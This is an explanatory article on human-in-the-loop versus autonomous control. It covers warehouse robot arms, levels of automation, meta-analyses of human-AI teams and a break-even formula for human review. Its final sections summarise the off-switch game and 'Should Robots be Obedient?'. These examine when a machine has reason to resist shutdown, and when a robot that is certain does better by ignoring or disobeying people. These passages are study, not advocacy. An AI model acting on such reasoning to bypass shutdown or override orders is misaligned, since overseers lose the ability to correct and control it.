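# Human-in-the-loop versus fully autonomous control under uncertainty

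## What a person can do inside a control loop

In human-in-the-loop control, a machine's action waits for or includes input from a person. Under full autonomy, nobody can affect what the machine does until the task ends. Many working systems fall between the two. For example, a driver watches the road while the car steers, or a programmer reads a command before an AI agent (a system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks) runs it.

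People use "human in the loop" to mean different things. Among simulator engineers, it means that a real pilot flies the simulated aircraft. In machine learning, it often means that people label the training data, and in debates about autonomous weapons, it means that a person must start each attack. Whether the person improves the outcome depends a good deal on which of these arrangements is used.

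### The loop

In a control loop, a machine senses its surroundings, decides what to do, acts, and observes the result, which informs its next decision. A thermostat does this with a single number, but a warehouse robot that lifts unfamiliar goods out of a pile needs far more information.

*Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (Wang, van Baar and colleagues, 2025) describes such an arm at Amazon. Cameras above the pile record colour and depth. Software divides the picture into separate items and proposes candidate picks, each of which specifies a position, a gripper angle and which suction pistons to activate. A trained model estimates each candidate's chance of success, and the arm should try one that scores high. A policy is the rule a machine uses to choose its next action from what it observes, and here it is roughly "take the pick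 most likely to work". Amazon also records which picks worked and trains the next version of the model on that record.

The last step, observing the result, is easy to overlook. In the box-packing robot of *OPA-Pack* (2025), software monitors the vacuum pressure in the suction cup, and when the pressure indicates a failed pick, the system rescans the scene and tries again. In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026), Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues describe a robot that sometimes failed at this step. While following a language model's plan to clear up rubbish in a mock home, it sometimes dropped an object without registering the drop, so the control loop continued with false information about the room and the robot searched for the object again and again.

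### Where the person comes in

Suppose a worker sits at a screen beside the warehouse arm. The most direct arrangement is for the worker to approve each pick before the arm acts. The screen shows the intended pick, and the arm waits until the worker accepts it or chooses another spot, so the worker's response time limits the arm's speed. Blocking or replacing the machine's choice is called an override.

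Alternatively, the arm goes ahead by itself while the worker watches and can interrupt, which is called human *on* the loop. The arm loses no time, but the worker may have a second or less to notice a bad pick and stop it before the suction cup lands.

The worker and the software can also contribute to the same movement, which is called shared control. The worker pushes a joystick towards an item while the software keeps the gripper square to the surface and clear of the bin wall. Hasegawa and colleagues also describe sliding autonomy, a coarser arrangement that splits a task into subtasks and assigns each to the robot or the operator as the situation demands.

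In a fourth arrangement, the help request, the worker does other things until the machine stops and asks for help, usually because it is uncertain. Amazon announced Vulcan, a touch-sensing robot arm, in May 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The company claims that Vulcan can handle about three quarters of the products Amazon sells, and that it can identify an item it cannot move and call on a human partner. In the rubbish-clearing system of Hasegawa and colleagues, the operator who answers a request takes over the robot through a headset, does the job, and reports in plain language what changed so that the language model can revise its plan.

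Lastly, the system can record the worker's override and train the policy on it, which makes the override a correction whose benefit comes later, on other items. The arm in the study by Wang and colleagues can try only one or a few picks per scene, so each record shows whether one pick worked and leaves the other candidates unlabeled. A worker who points to a better spot adds information that a "failed" label lacks.

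People commonly call all of these roles "human in the loop." A narrower usage reserves the term for cases where the machine's action waits for a person or includes the person's input, which covers approving actions, sharing control and answering the machine's requests. A worker can make corrections either in the loop or on the loop.

A person can also matter a great deal to a process without being in its control loop. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon system that packs goods into fabric shelves. A worker checks every item before it enters the system, looking for damage and for products the robot should not handle, such as liquids. One worker feeds three robot cells this way, and the designers want the cells to run without interruptions that need a human.

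### Levels of automation

The idea of sorting these arrangements on a scale is nearly fifty years old. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people operate underwater vehicles and manipulators from a distance. No robot of the time could do one-off seabed jobs alone, so the practical course was to add some computer assistance and leave the planning to people. This fitted supervisory control, an idea Sheridan was already working on, in which a person gives occasional instructions and receives information while a computer at the remote site closes the loop by itself. A slow link then delays new tasks but not the fast adjustments, which the computer makes on site.

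The scale that grew out of this work has ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the action, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the human. The difference between levels 5 and 6 may be important when the worker is away from the screen, because a level 5 arm waits for approval while a level 6 arm proceeds once the time limit passes.

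A single level of automation cannot describe a machine that does some steps alone and others with help. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore gave separate levels to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The warehouse arm that works with a worker's approval rates high on the first two, in the middle on choosing and high on carrying out the action. They also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". The worker who used to pick now checks picks, which calls for different skills.

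*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) follows this line from the undersea scale through the SAE levels of driving automation, which regulators and carmakers use, to software agents. For agents it adopts the scheme of Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, who define five levels by the role of the user. Their running example is a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI:

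- An operator plans the work, and the agent suggests search queries or summarises a page when asked.
- A collaborator edits the agent's plan, keeps some of the tasks and can take over any of the agent's.
- A consultant gives preferences and directions while the agent leads.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it meets a blocker, such as a login page or a consequential action that needs a signature.
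- An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

Feng and colleagues call the observer's agent fully autonomous, though strictly the off-switch still leaves a human on the loop, if barely. They mainly argue that a developer can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its ability. A very capable agent may have to consult its user before every action, while a limited one may run alone on a simple task. They also worry that an approver may lose interest and start approving requests without reading them.

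### Noise, ambiguity and change

A machine can be uncertain for different reasons, and a person's input does not help equally with all of them.

Uncertainty sometimes comes from poor measurement. The bottle has an exact position, but the depth camera misjudges it by a few millimetres. If the errors are independent, averaging *n* readings cuts the typical error to 1/√*n* of that of one reading, so four pictures halve it. Errors that repeat do not average out. If the camera misjudges a clear plastic container once, it will probably do so every time, and Hudson and colleagues report that the elastic bands across their shelves complicate the use of standard 3D vision. A person helps with measurement error only if they see something the sensors miss, for example by recognising the bottle from its cap.

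Ambiguity arises when the available information does not settle what the right action or goal is. For example, an order may list a blue mug when the bin contains two kinds, or a box may have a dented corner when nobody has told the machine whether dented boxes may ship. Sharper photographs would not answer either question. The person who wrote the order or runs the warehouse knows the answer and can give it in one short reply.

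A person can also help when conditions in use differ from those in which the machine was trained or tuned, which engineers call distribution shift. Hudson and colleagues faced this every day because a single warehouse holds more than a million different products, new ones arrive continuously, and the recorded mass and dimensions are only approximate. The model's own score may not reflect the shift. A model trained on last year's packaging can wrongly assign a high chance of success to a pick on a new kind of pouch. A worker who has opened such pouches at home may judge the pick more accurately, but this advantage shrinks when the packaging is just as new to the worker.

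One missed pick can involve more than one of these. Shiny film blurs the depth reading *and* the pouch is new.

### Error rate, latency and adaptation

An error rate is failures divided by attempts, and both terms need a definition. The data of Wang and colleagues contain about eleven successful picks for each failure, a failure rate of roughly 8%. That rate describes the older, hand-engineered strategy that chose the picks, and is little guide to the new model's performance. Researchers often report improvements as relative figures. In *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, Li, Keipour and colleagues (2025) cut pick failures by 20% compared with a rule-based method of proposing picks, over more than two million picks. A cut of that size would take a fleet from five failures per hundred picks to four.

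The definition of failure also matters. In *OPA-Pack*, the packing robot failed to pick up the object in 2% of attempts, which a second try can often fix. Errors in estimating an object's position caused collisions in 4% of trials, and 11% of the objects slid more than two centimetres sideways after the robot put them down. Counting failures only until the object is lifted would miss these slides. A supervisor may reduce the error rate equally by preventing broken glasses or repeat attempts, but the effects on costs may be very different.

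Latency is the time between an event and the response to it. For the arm alone, it runs from the camera image to the start of the movement. With a worker in the loop, it also includes the time to look, think and press a button. The shelf-packing robot of Hudson and colleagues has a target of 300 items an hour, or 12 seconds each. If a worker took a hypothetical 4 seconds to approve every item, the cycle would grow to 16 seconds and the rate would fall to 225 an hour. If the robot needed approval for only one item in ten, the average cycle would be 12.4 seconds and the rate about 290 an hour. Even this may overstate the delay, because the system plans the next item while it handles the current one, and an approval that arrives during that time adds no delay.

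Adaptation is how quickly performance improves with experience or recovers after a change. One way to measure this for the arm is to count the picks, or the human corrections, it needs before its error rate on a new product falls to the usual level. Machines can also adapt without human corrections. Wang and colleagues first trained their vision model to reconstruct partly hidden images from the warehouse, with no labels for success or failure, and got most of the benefit of that stage from about 1% of the images. So a claim that human corrections speed up learning needs a comparison with a machine that learns from its own results for the same length of time.

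### The fair comparison

Finding out whether a person helps requires measuring the person alone, the machine alone, and both together on the same task. With invented numbers for the warehouse, the worker alone makes the right pick 90% of the time, the arm alone 96%, and the arm with the worker approving each pick 93%. Over a thousand items, that is 100, 40 and 70 errors. The team makes 30 fewer errors than the worker alone but 30 more than the arm alone, so a comparison with only the worker would make the project look like a success. The team can do worse than the arm when the worker replaces more right picks than wrong ones. An override that turns a correct action into a wrong one is called a false override.

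Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call it augmentation when a person and a machine together do better than the person alone, and synergy when they do better than either does alone. The invented team has augmentation but not synergy.

| Task | Person alone | Machine alone | Together | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse picks (invented) | 90% | 96% | 93% | Augmentation only |
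| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Augmentation only |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | Augmentation and synergy |
| Clearing rubbish, items collected | 2.7 | 0.0 | 1.6 | Better than the machine only |

The hotel and bird figures come from one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss. Both tasks used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy, and people saw the AI's prediction before giving their own answer. People's skill differed between the tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it, which is a plausible guess made after seeing the results.

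The rubbish figures are from Hasegawa and colleagues, whose system waits for the robot to ask for help. Twelve participants had 25 minutes per condition to collect six pieces of rubbish. The robots alone collected nothing in any run, partly because items counted only if they reached the collection point, and the robots often got stuck before that. The difference between full remote control (2.7 items) and help on request (1.6) was not statistically significant, but twelve participants are too few to rule out a real difference. Every participant also did the conditions in the same order, with more practice before remote control. The count also leaves out the operator's time, which matters to an employer. Remote control occupies the operator for all 25 minutes, while help on request may leave some of that time free.

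Most published studies measure the person alone and the person with AI, but not the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 comparisons between people who worked with generative AI and people who worked alone. Only 171 of these also included the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the exact counts may be off, but the imbalance is too large for that to matter much. This omission matters when reading the field, because in studies that did measure both the person alone and the AI alone, the average team did worse than the better of the two. Augmentation, the team's gain over the person alone, is still the right yardstick where law, ethics or safety rules out using the AI alone.

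Amazon quotes its director of robotics AI, Aaron Parness, as saying of workers and its Vulcan robot that "the combination is better than either on their own". The company publishes no figures with the claim for workers alone, the robot alone or the two together. For the range of goods handled, the claim is almost true by definition, since the arm alone would leave about a quarter of the products untouched. The claim does not establish whether workers with Vulcan are also faster or damage fewer goods than workers without it.

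## When a human check lowers the error rate

In the invented warehouse, the arm did worse when a worker approved each pick. A different worker might have improved its results, and the same worker might have improved the results of a less accurate arm.

### The break-even point

Call the machine's error rate *e*. Let *h* be the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong action and puts it right, and *f* the false-override rate, as a share of the machine's right actions. Some errors survive because the reviewer misses them or replaces them with another mistake, and these make up a share *e*(1 − *h*) of all actions. The reviewer also adds errors by spoiling right actions, a share (1 − *e*)*f*. The error rate after review is the sum:

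*e′* = *e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The check lowers the error rate if *e′* is smaller than *e*, which rearranges to

*e* > *f* / (*f* + *h*)

The right-hand side is the break-even point. If the machine errs less often than this, it does better without the reviewer.

Suppose a reviewer fixes 60% of wrong actions and spoils 2% of right ones. The break-even point is 0.02/0.62, or 3.2%. For a thousand actions, the same reviewer produces these results with three different machines:

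| Machine's error rate | Errors before review | Fixed | Added by false overrides | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 120 | 16 | 96 |
| 3.2% | 32 | 19 | 19 | 32 |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 20 | 24 |

An equally careful reviewer cuts the worst machine's errors by more than half but more than doubles the best machine's. As the machine improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to catch and more correct actions to change by mistake. Even a perfect machine would have a 2% error rate after this review.

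A company can easily miss the point at which a human check starts to raise the error rate. If it keeps the approval step while upgrading the machine from a 20% error rate to 1%, its final error rate will fall from 9.6% to about 2.4%. The company will see that improvement, but nobody will find out that the rate would now be 1% without the check.

In the invented warehouse, the arm made too few mistakes for the worker's check to help. If the worker fixed half of the arm's bad picks, the drop in accuracy from 96% to 93% means that they also spoiled about 5% of the good ones. At those rates, the check breaks even when the arm is wrong about 9% of the time, and the arm was wrong only 4% of the time.

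A reviewer's own skill at the task matters less directly than one might expect. Someone who always substitutes their own answer, and is wrong 10% of the time whatever the machine does, has *h* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, so their break-even point is 10%, the same as their error rate. The reviewer in the table catches fewer errors but has a break-even point a third as high, because they override rarely and mostly when the machine is wrong.

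In practice, a reviewer's *h* and *f* are not fixed. The errors that remain in a better machine may also be hard for people to spot, and people who seldom see an error tend to check less closely. Both effects lower *h*. Greater trust in the machine may also lower *f* by leading to fewer false overrides. But if the machine errs 1% of the time, a reviewer who fixes 60% of its errors must wrongly override fewer than about one correct action in 165 to lower the overall error rate.

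The formula also counts every error as equally bad. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in radiology or bail decisions, a few rare errors may be extremely harmful, so it may be worth including a person who prevents them even if the AI is more accurate on average. If a wrong action by the machine is *k* times as harmful as a false override, the break-even point becomes *f*/(*f* + *kh*). With *k* = 10, the reviewer in the table helps any machine that errs more than about 0.3% of the time, including the best one. A false override can also be the more harmful error, for example when it cancels an operation that the patient needed, and the break-even point then rises.

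### What 106 experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the source of the terms augmentation and synergy, is also the largest check on this reasoning with measured data from before the spread of chatbots. It screened 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 and kept 74, which contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. Each experiment had to measure people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

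Because the experiments used different scores, the researchers converted every result to Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, with an adjustment for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. A negative value means the team did worse than what it was compared with.

| Team compared with | Experiments included | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
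|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | All | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Better of person and AI | All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Better of person and AI | Person stronger than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Better of person and AI | AI stronger than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Better of person and AI | Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Better of person and AI | Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

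On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone, but no better than whichever of the two was stronger alone. Teams outperformed the stronger party when it was the person and did worse than it when it was the AI. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to the arrangement in the review formula.

In the previous section's two tasks, detecting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in photographs, the AI was right 73% of the time, so *e* was 27% for both and the difference in outcome must come from *h* and *f*. On the reviews, where people alone were right only 55% of the time, errors rose from 27 to 31 per hundred once a person was involved, so participants must have spoiled four more answers per hundred than they corrected. If they fixed 9 of the AI's 27 mistakes, they spoiled 13 of its 73 right answers. On the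 birds, errors fell from 27 to 10 per hundred, so participants must have fixed at least 17 of the 27 mistakes, an *h* of at least 63%.

Decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options, made up about 85% of the comparisons. Creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, made up about 10%. The difference in team performance between the two was statistically significant, but the gain for creation tasks, based on only 34 comparisons, was not. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creation suits teams because it mixes parts that need human insight with routine filling-in that an AI does well. In the decision tasks, the person and the AI usually both made the whole decision, and somebody then had to choose between their answers.

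*Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* is a later, small hospital study of a creation task. It compared texts about end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. An estimated 85% of the AI drafts revised by a physician scored 4 or more, against 65% of texts by physicians alone and 53% of texts by the AI alone. The study used written scenarios at a single centre, and the raters judged the text, so it provides no evidence about effects on patients or families.

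The average of −0.23 is a poor guide to any one system, because 97.7% of the variation between the results was more than sampling noise could explain. Vaccaro and colleagues also left out tasks that neither a person nor an AI can do alone, where teams have the most to offer. The baseline is slightly unfair to teams, because the better of two measured scores is, on average, a little better than the true ability behind it. Chance helps decide which score comes out ahead. This probably matters only where the person and the AI had similar scores.

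The estimated gain over the person alone may be too high for a different reason. Small studies tended to report larger augmentation, which suggests that some studies with disappointing results were never published. The researchers found no such pattern for synergy.

### Evidence since mid-2023

The AI systems in those experiments were mostly older classifiers, and the results already varied by year. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on people's ability to supervise AI, notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect among the studies from 2022–23. This gave some reason to expect the losses to disappear with newer systems.

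AutoAnalysis, the 2026 update on generative AI by Vaccaro and colleagues, drew on an almost entirely different set of papers from the original analysis. It found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = +0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without eight outliers.

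In the 2024 analysis, a stronger person gained a good deal from working with a weaker AI. The update weakens that finding. In the generative AI studies, teams beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was. If that holds up, keeping a person involved wherever the person is better is a less reliable rule than it seemed, though handing the task to the weaker AI would still be a mistake.

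In the update, teams did better on both measures when the person and the AI handled different subtasks. The 2024 analysis had a similar result, but only three of its experiments had assigned the subtasks in advance, and their average gain could easily have been due to chance. In the update, explanations from the AI were also associated with larger gains over people alone, though they had made no measurable difference in the 2024 analysis. The researchers tested many such factors one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, and they call the results exploratory.

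A 2025 review by Liu and others pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. According to the summary in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians also did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) quotes the review as finding that teams did not outperform the AI alone. This is milder than the losses in the general meta-analyses, since a team can fail to beat the AI without doing worse than it.

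There is much less evidence for language models. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible studies up to June 2025. Clinicians using a language model had combined scores for diagnosis and management about 5 percentage points higher than clinicians alone, but this estimate came from two studies, and the plausible range for a new setting ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. In studies that also tested the AI alone, adding a clinician did not always improve results.

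Medical Economics also describes an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* by Emanuel and three co-authors. Based on this record, they expect that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, having a physician correct its errors will probably make the results worse. The review formula shows how that can happen, but only if *e* is below the break-even point, and AI being better than the physician does not guarantee this. Most of their supporting evidence comes from simulated cases, as they acknowledge, and two of the four have business interests in medical AI.

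### Different mistakes

A reviewer who is worse than the machine overall can still improve it, as long as two conditions hold. The person must get right some of the cases that the machine gets wrong, and must be able to tell which cases those are. Together these make the person and the machine complementary. (Many papers use "complementarity" for the result, which is called synergy here.)

How much the errors overlap puts a ceiling on *h*. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use a standard identity for this. If the person and the machine each have error rate *e* and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of cases that both get wrong is *e*² + ρ*e*(1 − *e*). Suppose both are wrong 20% of the time:

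- With ρ = 0, both are wrong on 4% of cases. The person could fix four fifths of the machine's errors.
- With ρ = 0.5, both are wrong on 12%, and the person could fix at most two fifths.
- With ρ = 1, they make exactly the same mistakes and the person can fix none.

So at ρ = 0.5, even a perfect judge of whom to believe could only cut the error rate from 20% to 12%. This is why two doctors who trained in the same place may be a poor check on each other. More hopefully, *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, an account of work led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes how language models and doctors made different mistakes and combining them gave the most accurate diagnoses. A person may also have information that the machine lacks, which further reduces the overlap in their mistakes.

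When a human and an AI make different mistakes, a human check helps only if someone can tell which of them is wrong. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a randomised study by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard, in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI alone beat 78% of them on a standard measure of how well a reader separates healthy from diseased patients, yet showing radiologists the AI's output did not improve their performance on average. They gave it less weight than it deserved. The AI's advice helped when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and did harm when the AI was uncertain.

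Rajpurkar proposes letting the AI read the cases on which it is confident and giving the rest to clinicians, who see its advice only when they are unsure. The review formula shows how much this kind of sorting can help. The machine that errs 1% of the time makes 100 errors in 10,000 actions. If the reviewer in the table checks every action, the errors rise to 238. If the machine instead flags 500 doubtful actions that contain 60 of the 100 errors, the error rate among them is 12%, far above the break-even point. Checking only those 500 fixes 36 errors and adds about 9, which leaves 73. The same reviewer can therefore raise or lower the same machine's error rate, depending on which cases reach the reviewer. The gain depends on how good the flagging is, and a machine that is confidently wrong will not flag its worst errors.

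### When combining cannot help

Theorists have tried to identify when no such arrangement can work. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, divide cases into types, such as easy and difficult patient records. The person and the algorithm each have an average loss, a measure of error, on each type. They assume that the team's loss on any one type lies between these two losses, depending on how much weight the person's judgement gets.

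Under that assumption, they prove that the team cannot beat both parties if one party is at least as good as the other on every type of case. The same is true if the person's judgement gets the same weight everywhere, because the team's loss is then an average of the two overall losses. To beat both, the team has to shift the weight towards whichever party is better on the case at hand.

In one example, a doctor grades disease severity with an average error of 0.75 grades, and an algorithm has an average error of 0.5. There are two equally common types of patient. The doctor's average error is 1.15 on type 1 and 0.35 on type 2, while the algorithm's is 0.2 and 0.8. If the doctor gives their own view a weight of 25% on type 1 and 75% on type 2, the overall average error falls to 0.45, better than either alone. When each party's error differs less between the types, the same weights give 0.53,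 slightly worse than the algorithm alone. If the doctor also trusts the wrong party on each type, the average error is 0.79, worse than either alone.

In the same model, any team that beats both the person and the algorithm alone on average must do worse than the unaided person on at least one type of case. In the example where the team beats both, type 2 patients had a loss of 0.35 with the doctor alone and 0.46 with the team. A hospital that adopted the system for its better average would make care worse for an identifiable group of patients, unless the doctor learned to ignore the algorithm completely for them.

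When a human and an AI each state how confident they are, going with the more confident one is not guaranteed to lower the error rate, even if both are perfectly calibrated (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024, *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*). Perfectly calibrated means, for example, that they are right 90% of the time when they claim to be 90% sure.

In a constructed example, a worker and the arm's software each predict whether each of 150 picks will succeed, and each is either 90% or 60% sure of every prediction.

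| Picks | Software right | Worker right | More confident one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 picks: they agree, both 90% sure | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 40 picks: they agree, both 60% sure | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 picks: they disagree, software 90% sure, worker 60% | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 picks: they disagree, worker 90% sure, software 60% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 150 | 120 | 120 | 110 |

The software and the worker are both calibrated. Each is right on 90 of the 100 picks where it is 90% sure and on 30 of the 50 where it is 60% sure, which is 80% overall. Following whichever is more confident gives only 73%. Calibration means that the software is right on 90% of all the picks where it is 90% sure. It doesn't guarantee the same accuracy on the picks where the worker disagrees, which are the only ones where it matters whose choice is followed.

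Peng and colleagues prove that this holds generally for yes-or-no predictions. Any fixed rule that turns the parties' calibrated probabilities into an answer will do worse than the *least* accurate party in some situation, unless the rule essentially always follows the same party. Averaging the probabilities and taking a majority vote both have this weakness. The theorem does not show that such situations are common, so such a rule may still work well in a particular warehouse.

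The one exception is that it is always safe to follow a calibrated party that is completely certain, though 95% certainty is not enough to guarantee this. Peng and colleagues suggest giving one party the decision and letting the other override only obvious mistakes. In the review formula, this corresponds to *f* = 0, where the break-even point is also zero and the check can never raise the error rate, however good the machine becomes.

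Guo and colleagues argue that once the two parties' errors are correlated beyond some threshold, no rule that uses only their answers and confidence can beat the better party. It makes sense that correlation limits the gain, given the ceiling on *h*. The threshold is less trustworthy, because its formula is an approximation for parties that are barely better than guessing, and the paper's own illustrations apply it at 75% and 80% accuracy. The result also doesn't cover discussion, in which two people, or a person and a chatbot, may arrive at an answer that neither had at the start.

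In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a person who weighs the evidence ideally always adds something, even to a much better AI, because they use whatever information the AI did not already have. This differs from Donahue and colleagues' result because they assume that the team cannot outperform both the person and the AI on a single type of case. Pooling information can do this, just as averaging two independent depth readings is more accurate than using either one.

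In the Bayesian model, problems arise when people treat the AI's view and their own as separate evidence even though both rest largely on the same facts. They therefore count the shared facts twice. With such people, the AI alone does best once its capability passes a certain level. That level is the person's own ability if their information overlaps heavily with the AI's. If the overlap is moderate, the level is higher, so the assisted person stays ahead for a while after the AI has overtaken the unaided person. Chess looks like a case of moderate overlap. According to Medical Economics, an unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and by 2017 computers alone had surpassed the best human-computer teams.

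According to Peng and colleagues, getting around the no-free-lunch result takes either independent errors, which nobody can guarantee between a person and an AI, or a record of how both did on the same cases. In the example with 150 picks, a log of past disagreements would show that the less confident party was right every time. Most laboratory participants had no chance to learn such patterns. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined all 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most neglected features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether their answers were right. Studies that did tell them showed higher synergy, though the evidence is tentative.

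Outside the laboratory, a worker who approves a bad pick sees the arm drop the item, but a worker who overrides the arm never finds out whether its pick would have worked. To estimate *f*, the warehouse would have to let the arm carry out a random sample of the picks that workers wanted to override, limited to cases where a failed pick does no harm.

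## When the person knows something the machine does not

A person sometimes knows something the machine cannot find out for itself, such as which of two blue mugs a customer meant. Similarly, a person with diabetes can tell an insulin pump that a meal is coming. In such cases the machine can act on its best guess or ask, and asking is not always better.

### The ask-or-act threshold

Suppose a machine can take an action that it estimates is good with probability *p*. A good action gains 1, a bad one loses *L*, and doing nothing gains 0. The machine can act immediately, or it can ask a person and act only if they approve. The person judges the action correctly with probability *r*, using evidence independent of the machine's.

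Acting at once is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, and asking is worth *pr* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*L*. Asking loses the good actions that the person wrongly blocks, which cost *p*(1 − *r*), and avoids the bad ones that they rightly block, which saves (1 − *p*)*rL*. So asking beats acting when

*r*/(1 − *r*) > *p*/((1 − *p*)*L*)

If a bad action does as much harm as a good one does good (*L* = 1), this reduces to *r* > *p*, so the person's reliability must exceed the machine's confidence. Higher stakes lower this threshold. With *p* = 0.95 and *L* = 10, the right-hand side is 1.9, so a person who is right about 66% of the time is good enough, whereas *L* = 1 would require more than 95%.

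If *L* is large, acting without approval may lose more than it gains on average, and the machine's best alternative to asking is then to do nothing. Asking beats doing nothing when *r*/(1 − *r*) > (1 − *p*)*L*/*p*, which is the earlier condition with its right-hand side inverted. The table gives the reliability the person needs to meet both conditions.

| Machine's confidence | *L* = 1 | *L* = 10 | *L* = 100 |
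|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 71% | 96% |
| 95% | 95% | 66% | 84% |
| 99% | 99% | 91% | 50% |

The lowest figure, in the bottom right corner, is for a machine that is 99% sure of an action whose failure would do a hundred times as much harm as its success would do good. Acting and doing nothing are then worth almost the same, so it is worth asking anyone who is right slightly more than half the time. When one option is clearly better, only a reliable person should be able to change the decision.

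This is the break-even formula for a reviewer, applied to a single action, but now the machine has to apply it using its own estimate of *p*. Suppose it is 99% sure but should be only 90% sure, with *L* = 10 and a person who is right 85% of the time. The machine calculates that acting is worth 0.89 and asking 0.83, so it acts. At the correct 90%, acting loses 0.10 on average, while asking would gain about 0.62.

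Asking also takes time. With *p* = 0.95, *L* = 10 and *r* = 0.9, asking raises the expected result by about 0.36. If the interruption would lower it by more than that, the machine should act without asking.

### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines what would remove that reason. In its model, a robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot aims at whatever is best for the human, but it is unsure how much the human values the action.

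If the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two moves, because the human lets every good action go ahead and stops every bad one. With the payoffs above, waiting beats the robot's next best move by the smaller of *p* and (1 − *p*)*L*, which is 0.5 when *p* = 0.95 and *L* = 10.

The advantage of waiting shrinks to zero as *p* approaches 1, because a robot that is certain what the human wants has nothing to learn from them. If the human might make a mistake, the robot does better by ignoring them. Waiting also has no value if a random event, such as a lightning strike, triggers the switch, because the shutdown then gives no information about whether the action was good.

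People make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to put an off switch within the child's reach. For less extreme cases, they model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. Suppose the person wrongly blocks 38% of the good actions, which gain only 1, but lets through fewer than 1% of the bad ones, which lose 10. At *p* = 0.95, asking this person is worth about 0.59, compared with 0.45 for acting without asking. Someone who is wrong more than a third of the time can still be worth asking if the errors are mostly about low-stakes actions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to other beliefs and other patterns of human error.

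In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty about what people want matched what the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less able to pick a good action to propose, and the loss in usefulness was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

### When the machine's model is wrong

The human in the off-switch game answers one question, whereas *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a human who gives a series of orders to a robot that may disobey. It compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders as evidence to estimate what the person wants, then takes the best action by that estimate.

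Suppose a robot estimates what a person wants from their orders and acts on that estimate. If the estimate is the proper average over everything the orders leave uncertain, this robot does at least as well as an obedient one in every round, and better unless the person never errs. To do better it must sometimes disobey, because an obedient robot can never do better than its orders. In the long run it follows an order only when the order is the best one. A less reliable person leaves more room for improvement, but the improvement takes longer because their orders are poorer evidence of what they want. Milli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that hands over control when its owner takes over in the snow, but not when a child turns on manual driving by accident.

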